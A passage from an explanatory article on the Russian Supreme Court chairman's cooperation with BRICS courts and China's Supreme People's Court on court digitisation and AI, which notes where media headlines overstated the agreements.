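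Krasnov had more success in separate meetings. He and the head of Indonesia's Supreme Court signed the first memorandum between their courts, which covers digital modernisation of court work, РАПСИ reported. He offered to share Russian work on AI with the United Arab Emirates, proposed closer digital cooperation to Belarus, and praised Kazakhstan's online court services. Agreements between two courts are easier to reach than a common text, but they don't create the shared risk assessments he wanted from the working group.

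### Whose control?

In his proposal on digital sovereignty, Krasnov says the justice infrastructure of "our states" should not depend on jurisdictions and platforms outside "our control". "Our control" could mean control by each country separately or by the BRICS countries collectively. Under the first reading, a Russian court couldn't depend on a Chinese platform any more than on an American one. Under the second, Chinese technology would be acceptable, and smaller members might exchange one foreign supplier for another.

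Running a foreign model on a closed network gives a court only partial control. The court still depends on the supplier for new versions and usually can't find out what data the model was trained on. If the model came from a country with different rules on detention or contracts, its drafts might reflect those rules in ways that are hard to notice.

The other jurisdictions rely less on the supplier's origin. Kerala restricts cloud services based on where confidential data go and which tools the High Court has approved. The AI Act applies the same high-risk requirements to European suppliers and foreign ones that sell their systems in the EU. This approach wouldn't prevent a foreign government from cutting off a service, but it deals with poor accuracy better than restricting suppliers by origin does.

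### The agreement with China

Krasnov took cooperation with China further than the talks in New Delhi when he and Zhang Jun, president of China's Supreme People's Court, signed an agreement in Beijing on 21 October. The Russian court's press service described it to РАПСИ as a practical basis for exchanging experience, developing digital technology in court proceedings, training staff and bringing the two countries' judges together. The agreement also provides for efforts towards uniform interpretation of treaties to which both countries are parties.

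AI features mainly in Krasnov's next proposal, a programme of cooperation for 2027 and 2028 that would include work on introducing AI into court proceedings. The business magazine Профиль reported in its headline that the two supreme courts had agreed to introduce AI jointly, which goes beyond the press service's description. Exchanging experience could mean a few visits and lectures, while joint introduction suggests shared software, which the court has not announced.

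When Krasnov met China's justice minister, He Rong, he asked the ministry to share its experience, according to a Moscow Times article that relies on the news agency Interfax. The article's headline, "Head of Russia's Supreme Court asks Chinese AI for help", was another exaggeration. Krasnov mentioned Chinese systems that offer legal services around the clock through offices, a telephone line and online services. These systems help people who need legal advice, not judges deciding cases.

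Krasnov also praised a document that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September, four days after he approved the Concept. РАПСИ called it a set of rules on AI in court proceedings and reported his view that it marks the end of the uncontrolled development of neural networks. The Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik gives the document's title as opinions on hearing disputes that involve AI, which suggests that it mainly concerns cases such as a customer suing over a chatbot's false answer. The rules for judges' own tools are in the 2022 opinions.

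In Beijing, Krasnov toured the Supreme People's Court's smart-court laboratory. His hosts showed him how they use digital tools to lighten judges' workload, fight corruption and make rulings uniform, Sputnik reported. Krasnov said that the aims and principles of the Concept largely match China's, including the judge's key role in decisions. They do, and both systems also lack outside supervision. Russian judges would benefit if their Supreme Court adopted the Chinese right to refuse the software's help but not the deviation warnings.
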